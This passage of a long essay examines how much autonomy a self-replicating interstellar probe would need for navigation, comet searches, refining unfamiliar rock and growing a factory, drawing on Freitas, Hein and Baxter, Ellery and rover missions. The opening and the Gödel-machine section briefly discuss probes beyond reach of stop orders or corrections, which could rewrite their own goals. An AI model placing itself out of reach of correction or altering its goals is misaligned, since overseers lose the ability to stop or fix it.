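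This limit changes little about a factory's daily operation, since a factory as far away as Andromeda already has to run itself. It matters for rarer messages, such as an order to stop or the correction of a mistake in the original goal. For most of the galaxies in the bottom row, no one at home could ever learn that a correction was needed. Olson notes that a superintelligence interested only in its home galaxy would gain nothing from settlements that cannot signal back. A paperclip maximizer would still gain from them, because its goal is for paperclips to exist, whether or not it hears about them.

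### Delay and difficulty

Light delay determines where a decision has to be made, but how hard it is depends on the decision itself. A thermostat in Andromeda would still have a simple task, even though it would be two and a half million light years from anyone who could adjust it. Working out how to refine an unfamiliar ore is hard even in a laboratory with experts nearby.

Designers can also make a decision easier without shortening the delay, for example by choosing a more predictable destination. In a letter to *Physics Today*, the radio astronomer Frank Drake objected that Tipler's probe would have to survey an unknown planetary system, choose a planet, moon or asteroid, and steer itself down to it. Its factory would then have to cope with many possible surfaces, some of which nobody could predict. Tipler replied that the probe would never land on a planet, because planets are too unpredictable.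 It would stop in the outer part of the system and look for asteroids and comets, which he expected to find around every star.

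## Travelling, arriving and surveying a new system

Under Tipler's answer to Drake, the probe doesn't have to land on a planet. It still has to reach a star, stop there, and find an asteroid or comet that nobody on Earth has seen. Astronomers can do part of this work before launch, because they can measure a good deal about a nearby star from Earth, but the on-board computer has to do the rest.

### Steering and braking

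An aiming error of one arcsecond, a 3,600th of a degree, would put a probe bound for Barnard's Star nearly two astronomical units (AU) off course, or nearly twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The star also moves across our sky by about ten arcseconds a year, so it would shift sideways by almost 1,000 AU during the 51-year flight of Freitas's probe. The senders can allow for this motion because the Gaia space telescope has measured it so precisely that the uncertainty over the whole flight is about 500,000 kilometres, somewhat more than the distance to the Moon.

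The probe must then find its own position and correct small errors in its course. As it travels, nearby stars appear to shift against more distant ones, and a computer can calculate the probe's position from a few of these shifts, using the same geometry at every star. In 2020 the New Horizons spacecraft, by then well beyond Pluto, photographed two nearby stars, and astronomers later calculated its position from the pictures to within about half an AU. Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in 1998 to test new technology, did a similar calculation on board, using asteroids as the nearby objects, and steered by the result.

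Freitas's probe has to start braking about 15,000 AU from its target. At 12 per cent of the speed of light it covers 21 AU a day, so starting its engines one day late would make it overshoot the star by slightly more than the distance from the Sun to Uranus. The senders can calculate when to start braking, but they cannot know exactly how the engines will perform after 43 years of coasting. The probe can measure its speed from the shift in the star's spectrum and adjust the thrust, which requires only *adaptive control*, the second of the four grades.

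Hein and Baxter expect arriving at Alpha Centauri to be harder, because the probe would approach two stars from outside the plane of their orbits and need a complex series of manoeuvres. But astronomers know those orbits well, so the senders could simulate the whole series in advance.

### Finding planets and comets

The designers of Daedalus chose Barnard's Star partly because the astronomer Peter van de Kamp had reported two planets like Jupiter there. Later measurements found neither. In 2024 and 2025 astronomers found four other planets, all much lighter than the Earth and orbiting in less than a week. Freitas's probe needs a gas giant for its fuel, and on present evidence it would not find one at Barnard's Star.

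Freitas relied on a theory that most single stars have at least one such planet. Surveys since then suggest that only a tenth to a fifth of Sun-like stars do, and a smaller share of red dwarfs like Barnard's Star. The people who send the first probes could choose a star known to have a giant planet, but later generations of probes would have to choose their own targets or wait for advice. Ellery expects them to head for stars rich in elements heavier than helium. Those elements show up in a star's spectrum from many light years away, so a probe could use a simple rule to choose.

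No present telescope could pick out a moon or comet 100 kilometres wide around another star. Freitas worked out how a probe might find one after arriving. As an alternative to a gas giant's moon, he considered a large comet, which might contain everything needed for one new probe. He took an estimate of three million comets within 40 AU of the Sun and assumed that one in a thousand was large enough, leaving 3,000 candidates. He calculated that the probe would have to search a millionth of a cubic AU every second to find one within five years.

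Within that range, a comet 100 kilometres wide that reflects a tenth of the light falling on it would have an apparent magnitude of +23 or brighter. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and +23 is about six million times fainter than the faintest star visible to the naked eye. Freitas concluded that a two-metre telescope could see the comet with 100-second exposures, and Daedalus was to carry five-metre telescopes.

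A sphere with a radius of 40 AU has a volume of about 268,000 cubic AU. At Freitas's rate, the probe would search only 158 of them in five years, or one part in 1,700, and would find on average one or two of the 3,000 comets there. He gives the telescope's field of view as at least one arcsecond, but a cone 40 AU deep would have to be about 16 arcseconds wide to hold the volume he needs from each exposure. This error makes little difference, because survey telescopes have much wider fields. Pan-STARRS, in Hawaii, has a 1.8-metre mirror and a field about three degrees across. With a field that wide, 6,000 exposures would cover the whole sky in a week, and a few repeats would show which points of light had moved.

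The brightness of the star matters much more. Freitas's magnitude is based on a star like the Sun, but Barnard's Star gives off about 2,300 times less visible light. Seen from near the star, a comet's brightness falls with the fourth power of its distance, because the light spreads out on the way to the comet and again on the way back. The same telescope would find a 100-kilometre comet only within about 6 AU. If comets were as common there as Freitas supposed and evenly spread, about nine of the 3,000 would be close enough. An infrared camera would detect comets farther away, since red dwarfs shine mostly in the infrared.

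Freitas set the comet plan aside because astronomers knew too little about how many comets there are and what they contain. The search needs little intelligence, because software can already compare pictures of the same patch of sky and pick out the dots that have moved. Mathematicians have known since 1801 how to calculate an orbit from a few sightings. In 2025 the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile reported 2,104 new asteroids from about ten hours of observations.

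### Choosing a site and sending scouts

Once Freitas's probe has found a planet with suitable moons, its computers have to choose a moon by remote sensing and put the probe into orbit around it. They then launch a network of small satellites to map the ground and look for ore. Over the centuries, the factory's mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the base, 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. A circle of that size covers about 4 per cent of the surface of a moon 100 kilometres wide, so the computers have to choose a large area to mine as well as a safe place to land.

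Observations from a distance can be badly wrong about the ground, even within the solar system. Before NASA launched OSIRIS-REx to collect a sample from the asteroid Bennu, telescope and radar observations had led the mission's scientists to expect broad patches of fine gravel. The spacecraft arrived in December 2018 and found boulders nearly everywhere. The team had planned for a landing area 50 metres across, but the safe part of the best site was about 16 metres across. They also dropped their plan to guide the descent with a laser rangefinder and instead used software that compared camera pictures with a stored map of the surface. The spacecraft took its sample in October 2020, nearly two years after arriving.

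OSIRIS-REx used adaptive control to fly its final descent without help, more than 18 light minutes from Earth, and would have backed away if it had been heading for a hazard. The replanning was *on-site design*, the third grade, except that the designers were on Earth and could exchange messages with the spacecraft in under 40 minutes.

A replicating probe would have no such team, but unlike OSIRIS-REx, which had to sample Bennu, it could reject a boulder-covered asteroid and look for raw material on another. Its designers, knowing about Bennu, could also give it both methods of guidance.

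Moving a whole starship from one candidate body to the next would use a lot of fuel, so it makes sense to send scouts first. Freitas's probe carries 100 tonnes of them, such as orbiters, balloons, rocket planes and landers. The senders can decide in advance which instruments to pack and which kinds of body to visit first, but the probe has to choose the actual destinations and divide its radio time among the scouts. Hein and Baxter describe two ways to organise the computing. The main ship could do most of it for simple scouts, which is efficient but means that losing the ship ends the mission. Alternatively, each scout could carry a capable computer, which is safer, but a self-replicating probe would then have to make many more computers from local material.

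### What spacecraft have done unaided

Spacecraft have already done small versions of most of these jobs, with much human preparation. In May 1999, NASA let a program named Remote Agent run Deep Space 1 about 100 million kilometres from Earth. Controllers sent it goals instead of a timed list of commands. One part of the program turned the goals into a plan, a second carried out the plan, and a third compared sensor readings with models of the hardware to diagnose faults. Engineers simulated several faults, including a stuck thruster, and the program found a way round them.

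During the first run, however, two of the program's processes were left waiting for each other, and it failed to shut down the engine on time. Ground tests had not triggered this error. The controllers stopped the program, found the cause, and gave it a shorter plan, which it completed on 21 May. Remote Agent could choose its own actions, but people had written the models it reasoned with, and people had to intervene when its code failed.

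In July the asteroid Braille was too faint for the spacecraft's separate navigation software to find, so the camera was pointing the wrong way at the closest approach. The software could follow a moving target well enough, but its designers had expected a brighter one.

DART, a NASA spacecraft built to crash into an asteroid, did better in September 2022. It steered itself for the last four hours towards Dimorphos, which is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid. For most of that time the two asteroids looked like a single point of light. DART first distinguished Dimorphos a little over an hour before impact, then locked on and hit it at about six kilometres a second, roughly 25 metres from its centre, even though nobody had known its shape beforehand. But navigators on Earth had guided DART for the previous ten months, and its programmers had written its software to look for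 two bodies and hit the smaller one. They had also tested the software in flight on Jupiter and its moon Europa.

Mars rovers have the longest record of autonomy on the ground. According to IEEE Spectrum (2026), Curiosity drove about 6.2 per cent of its distance autonomously, compared with about 90 per cent for Perseverance up to October 2024. The navigation paper that IFLScience quotes says Perseverance used its own software to evaluate the terrain for about 90 per cent of 32.1 kilometres. It did not choose where to go. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* quotes NASA as saying that engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) plan each day's activities and the rover drives itself once it sets off. It can look about 15 metres ahead and steer around obstacles.

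*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* reports that the rover has driven as far as 699.9 metres without human review. Its longest single-day drive covered 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes (JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record*, 2025). On 11 October 2026, it broke the record for total distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026), passing the 45.16 kilometres that the rover Opportunity had taken nearly 15 years to cover (IFLScience, 2026).

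Rovers also choose some of their scientific targets. A program named AEGIS searches wide-angle pictures for rocks, ranks them by criteria that scientists set and only they can change, and points a laser instrument at the best one. Brown (2026), in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix for one physical problem*, puts its accuracy at 93 per cent. When its developers tested it on Curiosity, they estimated that aiming blindly would have hit the kind of rock they wanted only 24 per cent of the time.

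Since 5 October 2023, Perseverance has also rescheduled its own activities. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) explains that the ground team previously set a fixed time for each one. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how the team planned cautiously because it could not predict exactly how much energy and time an activity would use. The new scheduler revises the plan when, for example, an activity fails or finishes early. To save computing time, it never reconsiders an activity it has already placed, according to a presentation by JPL (2025). *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a gain of more than 10 per cent in scientific productivity. A probe with dozens of scouts could use the same kind of scheduler to divide power and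 radio time among them.

### The drives that a language model planned

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by AI. Human drivers normally study the terrain and set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. According to NASA, JPL gave that job to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, which can also interpret images. Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Claude ran on Earth, and the rover's software still assessed the ground during the drives.

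Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how much people contributed. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own drafts. The engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked more than 500,000 variables, and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor they divided the route more finely, because ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. This correction therefore reflects missing information more than poor judgement. A probe could give its computer both sets of pictures, but nobody could give it years of experience driving on that particular world.

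Engineers continue to hand more of the work to the spacecraft. NASA (2026) reports promising results from drone flights testing a guidance system for planetary landings. The asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to launch a spacecraft in 2027 that would complete its mission "without a single command from the ground" after separating from its rocket (Wall, 2026).

### Explorers and Philosophers

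Hein and Baxter describe four types of probe. The two that matter most at this stage are the Explorer, which has a preset mission, and the Philosopher, which sets its own. An Explorer, such as Daedalus, goes to a system whose properties its senders already know from remote observation, and it can make spare parts from stored designs. It cannot wait for orders when it meets something new, so it has to handle unexpected conditions and broken equipment itself, without changing its mission.

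A Philosopher notices unexpected phenomena, proposes explanations and tests them, while respecting limits such as rules against contaminating planets. Hein and Baxter take an example from Greg Bear's novel *Queen of Angels*, in which a probe at Alpha Centauri sees circular structures on a planet, suspects that aliens built them, and later disproves this.

A self-replicating probe does not fit neatly into either type. Hein and Baxter discuss such probes under the Philosopher, but in their list of capabilities only the Founder, which prepares a habitat for settlers, can identify resources, process them and build things. A probe that needed only raw material would require those industrial skills but not the Philosopher's curiosity. Hein and Baxter think most missions do not need general intelligence, because narrow but powerful AI could in principle do the specific tasks.

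To compare the types, they borrow a measure from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who defines *pragmatic general intelligence* as achieving complex goals in complex environments. An agent π has the score

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T),

where the sum covers every environment μ, goal g and period of time T. The weight ν(μ) is larger for environments that the agent is more likely to meet, and γ(g, μ) is larger for goals that matter more there. V is the agent's expected success, from 0 to 1. The score rewards both breadth and skill. In Hein and Baxter's example, which leaves out the weights, an agent that scores 0.2 on each of two goals ties with a specialist that scores 0.4 on one.

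Suppose an Explorer's only goal is to find a usable asteroid, and it succeeds 90 per cent of the time in systems like ours and 10 per cent of the time elsewhere. If 80 per cent of its destinations are like ours, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If only 10 per cent are, it scores 0.18, and if none are, it scores 0.1.

Hein and Baxter's warning about pre-trained systems corresponds to a score that falls to zero, because they assume that the Explorer earns almost no reward in environments unlike the Solar System. This amounts to replacing the 10 per cent in the example with zero. The equation therefore restates their assumption and is not evidence for it.

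### How pre-trained systems cope with the unfamiliar

Tests of image recognition give some idea of how steep the fall is. In 2021 OpenAI compared two systems that each identified about 76 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection. One had been trained only on ImageNet, and its score fell to 33 per cent on household objects photographed in odd positions and places. The other, CLIP, had learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, and it scored 72 per cent on the same pictures. On a third set, made up of pictures that had fooled an earlier classifier, the first system scored 3 per cent and CLIP scored 77.

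Hein and Baxter's claim therefore fits the narrow systems they had in mind in 2018 better than later ones. Even a narrow system can keep much of its ability when its surroundings change, although some changes may make it fail almost completely. Broad training makes the loss of ability much smaller.

The rover drives support the same conclusion, since Claude was not built to plan rover routes but still produced ones that needed only small changes. This counts against a strong reading of Ellery's argument that large language models suit the human social world but not the physical one, because they have no experience of sensing and moving. Ellery recommends combining neural networks with explicit symbols that sensors tie to real objects. On Mars, though, a language model could plan routes well enough while other software handled the ground under the wheels.

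But Mars was already familiar. Scientists had studied it for decades, and JPL's engineers passed on what they had learned from driving there. Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, argues that AI is not yet intelligent enough to navigate the unknown and keep human travellers safe. But a crewed ship must meet a stricter standard than a replicating probe, because its senders cannot accept a few failures.

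A new place is also more unfamiliar for some tasks than for others. In 2023 Perseverance crossed a much denser boulder field than any it had encountered before. It could do this because its developers had tested the software on crowded obstacle courses on Earth, and rocks are obstacles in much the same way anywhere. Likewise, gravity works the same way at another star, so a program that can calculate a comet's orbit here could also do so there. Its information about which minerals usually occur together might be much less reliable.

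Hein and Baxter suggest that a Philosopher could overcome the Explorer's limits by being a *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will bring more reward. They conclude that it would never score lower than an Explorer. That holds only if the proof starts from correct assumptions about the surroundings, which a newly arrived probe lacks. Such a machine could also rewrite its own goal, which would be a drawback for a paperclip maximizer sending out probes.

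### Looking for material and looking for knowledge

A probe that only needs raw material can ignore almost everything it sees. Its designers can give it a list of acceptable sizes, orbits, spectra and surface conditions, and program it to use the first body that meets them. It can avoid a strange object without having to explain it. If no body meets the criteria, the probe fails in that system, and the senders have to hope that other probes succeed elsewhere.

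Science takes more intelligence because the most valuable object in the system may be a strange one. An Explorer can use adaptive control to measure a planned list of things, as AEGIS does on a small scale. A Philosopher has to decide which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer, which requires *general intelligence*, the fourth grade.

| Decision | To find usable material | To do original science |
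|---|---|---|
| Course correction | Adaptive control | Adaptive control |
| Braking | Adaptive control | Adaptive control |
| Finding planets and small bodies | Adaptive control | Adaptive control for the catalogue, general intelligence to explain oddities |
| Choosing a landing site | Adaptive control, if the probe can reject difficult sites | On-site design, if the most interesting site is a difficult one |
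| Dispatching scouts | Adaptive control, with stored priorities | General intelligence, to choose new questions |

The middle column assumes that acceptable bodies are common enough for the probe to be selective. How common they are depends on what its factory can use. Nearly any asteroid will do if the factory can work with ordinary rock, but if it needs a rare ore in a particular form, the probe may have to search for a very long time or learn to process something else.

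## Mining and refining unfamiliar rock

A probe's refinery determines whether it can use an ordinary asteroid. Von Neumann's machine found its girders ready-made, but a probe has to separate iron from the oxygen, sulphur and nickel that come with it, then make an alloy of known strength. It has to do something similar for every other material in its blueprint. Its designers know only roughly what the rock will contain, because nobody can assay an asteroid at another star before launch.

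### Sixty billion tonnes of rock

Freitas calculated how much rock his factory would need to build one new probe. He assumed a moon with the composition of an average asteroid, which is about 75 per cent silicate minerals, 20 per cent nickel-iron and 6 per cent iron sulphide. If the probe contains a mass m of some element, and that element makes up a fraction c of the rock, the factory has to process m/c of rock to get it. The factory has 500 years, or 1.57 × 10¹⁰ seconds. For molybdenum, a metal that keeps its strength when very hot, this gives

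6.39 × 10⁷ kg ÷ (1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.57 × 10¹⁰ s) ≈ 2,540 kg of rock per second.

The flows for all the elements total 3,860 kg per second, or about 61 billion tonnes over the 500 years. The table shows the four elements that need the most rock and three common ones for comparison.

| Element | Mass in the probe (tonnes) | Parts per million of the rock | Rock needed (kg per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
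| Molybdenum | 63,900 | 1.6 | 2,540 |
| Beryllium | 10,400 | 1 | 662 |
| Rhodium | 595 | 0.2 | 189 |
| Tin | 1,750 | 1 | 111 |
| Titanium | 41,800 | 800 | 3.3 |
| Aluminium | 363,000 | 11,000 | 2.1 |
| Iron | 5,890 | 286,000 | 0.001 |

Two-thirds of the rock has to be mined for molybdenum and hardly any for aluminium, even though aluminium makes up nearly two-thirds of the probe's unfuelled mass. The probe contains so much molybdenum because Freitas kept the materials used in Daedalus, whose designers chose a molybdenum alloy for the engine bells.

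Freitas also calculated an extraction ratio, the number of kilograms of rock needed for each kilogram of product:

R = Σ pᵢ/cᵢ,

where pᵢ is an element's share of the product and cᵢ is its share of the rock. The ratio is 1.10 × 10⁵ for the probe and 2.68 × 10⁴ for the factory, so a kilogram of probe takes about 110 tonnes of rock and a kilogram of factory about 27 tonnes. These sums treat each load of rock as a source of only one element. A refinery that took everything useful from every load would need 2,540 kg per second for the probe, the amount for molybdenum alone.

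The factory's ratio is much less reliable than it looks. Freitas had no parts list for the factory, so he assumed that it had the same composition as everything the United States consumed between 1972 and 1976, except for a few materials such as the carbon black in tyres. He kept lead, which Americans then used mostly in car batteries and petrol. Lead makes up 0.34 per cent of his assumed composition but only 0.15 parts per million of the rock, so it contributes 22,600 to the ratio, about 84 per cent of the total. Without lead, a kilogram of factory would take about four tonnes of rock.

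### Designing out the rare elements

The twelve elements that need the most rock make up 14 per cent of the probe's unfuelled mass and account for 99.6 per cent of the digging. A probe without them would need about 15 kg of rock per second. Replacing them with the same mass of aluminium would add less than half a kilogram per second. By Freitas's scaling, the refineries would shrink from 59,000 tonnes to about 240 tonnes.

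Aluminium melts at 660 °C, so it could not replace molybdenum in the hottest parts of the engine, and the designers might have to accept a heavier or less efficient engine. But they could make that choice before launch, with the help of laboratories on Earth. Ellery suggests something similar for the control rods of a nuclear reactor built on the Moon. The usual stainless steel contains 2 per cent molybdenum and 2 per cent manganese, both hard to obtain there, and he thinks designers could adjust the reactor to do without them.

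Freitas considered keeping the rare elements and making them from common ones by bombarding atoms with neutrons. That would have cut the flow to 1,110 kg per second, but the power supply would have weighed nearly seven times as much as the factory.

A probe could also look for richer ore. Underground hot water has concentrated molybdenum in some of Earth's deposits to about 0.2 per cent, more than a thousand times Freitas's figure. His "semi-intelligent" mining robots and survey satellites search for such deposits, though his ore budget doesn't depend on finding any. That caution seems right, since a small moon that never had much flowing water may have few veins.

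### Would the rock be unfamiliar?

Ellery expects rock at other stars to be much like ours. He bases this on Bowen's reaction series, the order in which minerals crystallise as magma cools. Olivine, an iron and magnesium silicate, forms early, followed by pyroxene. Calcium-rich feldspar also forms early, and feldspars richer in sodium and potassium form later. The order follows from the chemistry of the melt, which should be the same everywhere.

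Ellery supports this with two kinds of observation. Astronomers have detected silicon monoxide gas and silicate crystals around one very young star, which suggests that solids condense there in the same sequence as they did around the Sun. The spectra of some white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars, also show debris from asteroids that fell into them. In the cases Ellery cites, the debris is mostly oxygen, magnesium, silicon and iron, as in our asteroids, although it contains more of the elements heavier than calcium. He concludes that geochemistry is "broadly universal".

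Other white dwarfs fit this less well. In 2021 the geologist Keith Putirka and the astronomer Siyi Xu worked out the likely rock types of planets that 23 white dwarfs had swallowed. One resembled the Earth's mantle, but most had no direct counterpart in the solar system. Some would have been rich in both quartz and pyroxene. These minerals are familiar even though their proportions are not, so a refinery that can separate minerals and treat each by its own method would handle such rock better than one designed for a particular rock.

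A reader commenting on an essay by the science journalist Keith Cooper goes further than Ellery, suggesting that comet clouds are so alike that a replicator may need very little intelligence. That may be true of ice and common silicates, but finding plenty of iron in a spectrum reveals almost nothing about which mineral holds a trace of tantalum. Ellery's argument is therefore strongest for a probe made of common elements, which would also need the least rock.

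### From lunar rock to metal

Ellery has proposed a set of linked processes for turning lunar minerals and asteroid metal into nearly everything a self-replicating factory needs. The main branches are these:

| Raw material | Treatment | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Ilmenite, an iron and titanium oxide | Heat with hydrogen | Iron, titanium dioxide, water |
| Anorthite, a calcium feldspar | Dissolve in hydrochloric acid, then heat | Alumina, silica, calcium chloride |
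| Olivine | Dissolve in hydrochloric acid, add sodium hydroxide, then heat | Magnesia, silica |
| Orthoclase, a potassium feldspar | Treat with hydrochloric acid | Clay for porcelain insulators |
| Nickel-iron from asteroids | React with carbon monoxide | Pure iron, nickel and cobalt |
| Carbon-bearing gases and silicon | React over catalysts | Silicone plastics and oils |

Anorthite shows how the branches connect. It dissolves in acid as follows:

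CaAl₂Si₂O₈ + 8HCl + 8H₂O → CaCl₂ + 2AlCl₃·6H₂O + 2SiO₂.

The silica can become glass. Heating the aluminium chloride to about 100 °C leaves aluminium hydroxide and recovers six of the eight units of acid. At 400 °C the hydroxide turns into alumina, a hard ceramic that is also the raw material for aluminium. The rest of the chlorine leaves as calcium chloride, which can be melted and used as the bath for a process that removes oxygen from metal oxides with electricity. This process can produce aluminium, titanium, magnesium, iron or silicon, depending on which oxide goes in.

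The nickel-iron branch works because nickel and iron form gases with carbon monoxide under different conditions. Nickel does so at 55 °C and ordinary pressure, whereas iron needs 175 °C and 100 times that pressure. The factory can therefore separate the metals as gases, then break the gases down to recover pure metal and reuse the carbon monoxide.

Recycling matters because hydrogen, carbon and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. A refinery that lost 1 per cent of its remaining chlorine in each cycle would lose nearly two-thirds of its original supply in a hundred cycles.

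Adding an element to the chain can require a new branch. To get chromium for stainless steel, the factory would react the mineral chromite with sodium carbonate and oxygen, add sulphuric acid, treat the result with sulphur dioxide and add the resulting chromium oxide to the molten bath. Ellery's chain already makes or uses all these chemicals, so the branch needs more equipment but no new reagents. Even so, he rejects more efficient reactors that need more exotic alloys, because each alloy would complicate the refinery.

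Ellery's group has extracted silica, alumina and aluminium from simulated lunar soil. The chemistry of most other steps is well known, and some are old industrial processes. But nobody has yet run the whole chain as a closed loop, where small losses and impurities would build up.

### Rough processes and pure products

Hein and Baxter are less optimistic about a standard set of processes. They think that asteroids, comets, planets and moons around other stars might differ a good deal in composition and in how easy they are to mine, so they expect the probe's AI to find it very hard to adapt the design. They think sintering, which heats grains until they stick together, could make this easier. It works on many kinds of loose soil, so a factory could use it almost anywhere, though its products may be weaker. High-purity metals and alloys need processes specific to each one.

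A recent test described in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing* (Tomaswick, 2026) illustrates this trade-off. NASA and the company Lunar Resources melted 25 kg of simulated lunar soil in a near vacuum and passed an electric current through it. The process should work anywhere on the Moon, because it needs only soil and electricity. In nine hours it produced 575 grams of oxygen, about 6% of the oxygen in such soil, while the metals collected at the bottom as slag. The oxygen would be breathable after some cleaning, but a factory would have to separate the metals before using them to make a motor or a computer chip.

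One machine in Freitas's design, an electromagnetic isotope separator, almost avoids the trade-off. It turns material into a beam of charged atoms and uses a magnet to sort them by mass, so it doesn't matter which mineral they came from. Freitas proposed it only for difficult separations, such as zirconium from hafnium. It is too slow to process all the rock, since each ten-tonne unit carries a current of one ampere, enough to sort about 22 grams a day. Sorting 3,860 kg per second would take some 15 billion units, which together would weigh two and a half times as much as all the rock they processed. A probe could use such machines for the final separations, but it would first need ordinary chemistry to remove nearly all the unwanted material.

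### Driverless trucks and the people behind them

Moving this much rock without drivers is already possible. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 trucks converted to run without drivers have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material at Roy Hill, an iron mine in Western Australia. Freitas's factory would take about four years to dig that much. Nordqvist's *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi has more than 1,700 driverless vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines.

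These mines still employ people. Roy Hill has a control centre in Perth, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and mechanics maintain the trucks. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans, 2026) describes operators retraining workers and redefining their jobs. The next step is to coordinate whole fleets, which the industry has yet to prove at commercial scale (Gonzalez, 2026, *Autonomous mining's next challenge*).

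Refineries on Earth also use adaptive control, in which instruments measure the composition of the crushed ore and software adjusts the grinding speed, temperature or dose of chemicals from minute to minute to keep the product within limits. But metallurgists choose the sequence of steps beforehand, after testing samples from that deposit, and operators step in when the readings stop making sense. People therefore do most of the work that an unfamiliar ore would require.

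Work on lunar material is at a much earlier stage. *Moon Mining* (2026), a briefing by the US Government Accountability Office, says that nobody has yet demonstrated any of the technologies in an active lunar mining operation. NASA tested a drill on the Moon in March 2025, but the test ended early because the vehicle carrying the drill fell on its side in a crater. A soil-analysis instrument on the same mission worked. In July 2025, researchers reported using concentrated light to release water from lunar soil that China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back, according to Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026).

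In the oxygen test, a team of engineers rebuilt the vacuum chamber, made a cart of instruments to analyse the gas, heated the soil for two days and turned down the external heaters once the current was keeping it hot. They used simulated soil, which manufacturers mix to a known recipe. The test shows that the chemistry works in a near vacuum, but not whether a machine could handle unexpected rock.

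### When the stored process fails

A probe can find less of an element than its designers expected, or find it in a form they did not plan for. Adaptive control can handle a shortage. If the rock in Freitas's example held half as much molybdenum as he assumed, the factory would follow the same steps but take about 830 years instead of 500. His inspection robots sample the ore and test the purity of each product, which gives the controllers the measurements they need to adjust the flow.

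An unexpected form is harder to deal with, as the history of steel shows. In 1856 Henry Bessemer announced a quick way to make steel by blowing air through molten iron. It worked in his trials, but the ironmakers who bought licences got brittle metal. By luck, Bessemer had used iron with very little phosphorus, and most British ore contained more. Blowing longer or hotter did not help, because the furnace's acidic lining kept the slag from absorbing the phosphorus.

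Bessemer bought purer iron, much as a probe might reject an unsuitable asteroid. Sidney Gilchrist Thomas found a chemical solution in the late 1870s by lining the furnace with a basic material and adding lime. His cousin Percy Gilchrist tested it in a converter that held only a few kilograms of iron. This was on-site design, because no adjustment of the old process would have worked. Hein and Baxter imagine a machine that would design in much the same way, by examining the available resources, proposing designs, and testing them in simulations or small prototypes before building anything large.

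The blueprint of a probe launched today could include Thomas's method and every other published refining method, along with tests for choosing one that suits a sample, so the probe would not have to repeat his work. Choosing a method by following those tests is still adaptive control, even if the list has thousands of entries. The factory must also be able to build the equipment for the chosen method from materials it can already refine, and designers could check that in advance for each method.

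That leaves problems that nobody on Earth has solved, or that people have solved only with materials the probe lacks. An essential element might occur only in a mineral that none of the stored methods can break down. An impurity might use up the chlorine faster than the factory could recover it, or ruin a catalyst. Trouble is most likely with computer chips, because a few atoms of boron in a billion can change how silicon conducts. The usual method of purifying silicon, melting and slowly refreezing it, removes boron poorly. Chipmakers on Earth remove the boron by turning the silicon into a gaseous compound and distilling it, but another contaminant might behave too much like that compound for distillation to separate them.

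For structural metal, a probe could usually reject the deposit or accept a weaker alloy. It would have less freedom with chips because it cannot work without them. If its schedule allowed, a factory at Barnard's Star could send a description of the problem to engineers at home and wait at least 12 years for an answer, still less than the two decades steelmakers waited for Thomas's solution. Farther away, or on a tighter schedule, the probe would need to do the design work itself. It could then add the solution to the blueprint, so its descendants would need only adaptive control to process the same ore.

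## Growing a factory from a landed seed

After refining metal, a probe's factory must turn it into machines, including more refineries, until the factory is large enough to build a starship. Freitas's 1980 design is useful for judging how much of this work is routine because he estimated the mass and output of every kind of machine involved.

### Thirteen kinds of robot

The seed lands with a few ageing repair robots and most of the power supply from the ship's last stage. At first it uses less than 5 per cent of the 412 megawatts available, so the factory can make other machines before it builds power plants. Freitas divides the machinery into 13 kinds of robot, though some are more like refineries or warehouses.

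| Robot | Job | In the seed (tonnes) | In the factory (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | Refine ore and make reagents | 111 | 59,100 |
| Aerostats | Float in the gas giant's atmosphere and collect fuel | 54 | 101,000 |
| Miners | Find and dig ore | 4.8 | 2,570 |
| Metallurgists | Make alloys, plastics and pure crystals | 1 | 59 |
| Computers | Run the factory and store the blueprint | 64 | 7,610 |
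| Fabricators | Make parts | 82.5 | 27 |
| Assemblers | Put parts together | 82.5 | 27 |
| Warehousers | Store parts and fuel | 5 | 1,040 |
| Crawlers | Haul loads on the ground | 3.5 | 292 |
| Tankers | Carry fuel from the planet to the moon | 0 | 71,600 |
| Wardens | Repair the other machines | 0 | 39,100 |
| Verifiers | Inspect ore, materials and parts | 0 | 391 |
| Power plants | Generate electricity | 0 | 550 |
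| Reserve | Not assigned | 34 | 63,000 |

The figure for aerostats includes every one the factory would build in 500 years. Each lasts about 19 years, so the factory has to build 560 to keep 21 in the air. A fleet of 100 tankers carries fuel from the aerostats to the moon, and a tanker arrives about every six days.

A factory that builds more of itself needs a different mix of machines from one that builds a probe. After 500 years, the robots therefore rearrange the standard modules that the machines share, then start on the probe. Freitas mentions this step only briefly, although it could mean rearranging much of a factory as heavy as a large oil tanker.

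### Why the seed grows first

A factory that makes more machinery gets faster as it goes, whereas one that makes starship parts stays the same size. Suppose that each kilogram of machinery produces X kilograms of new machinery a year. The total mass M then grows in proportion to itself:

dM/dt = XM, so M(t) = M₀e^(Xt),

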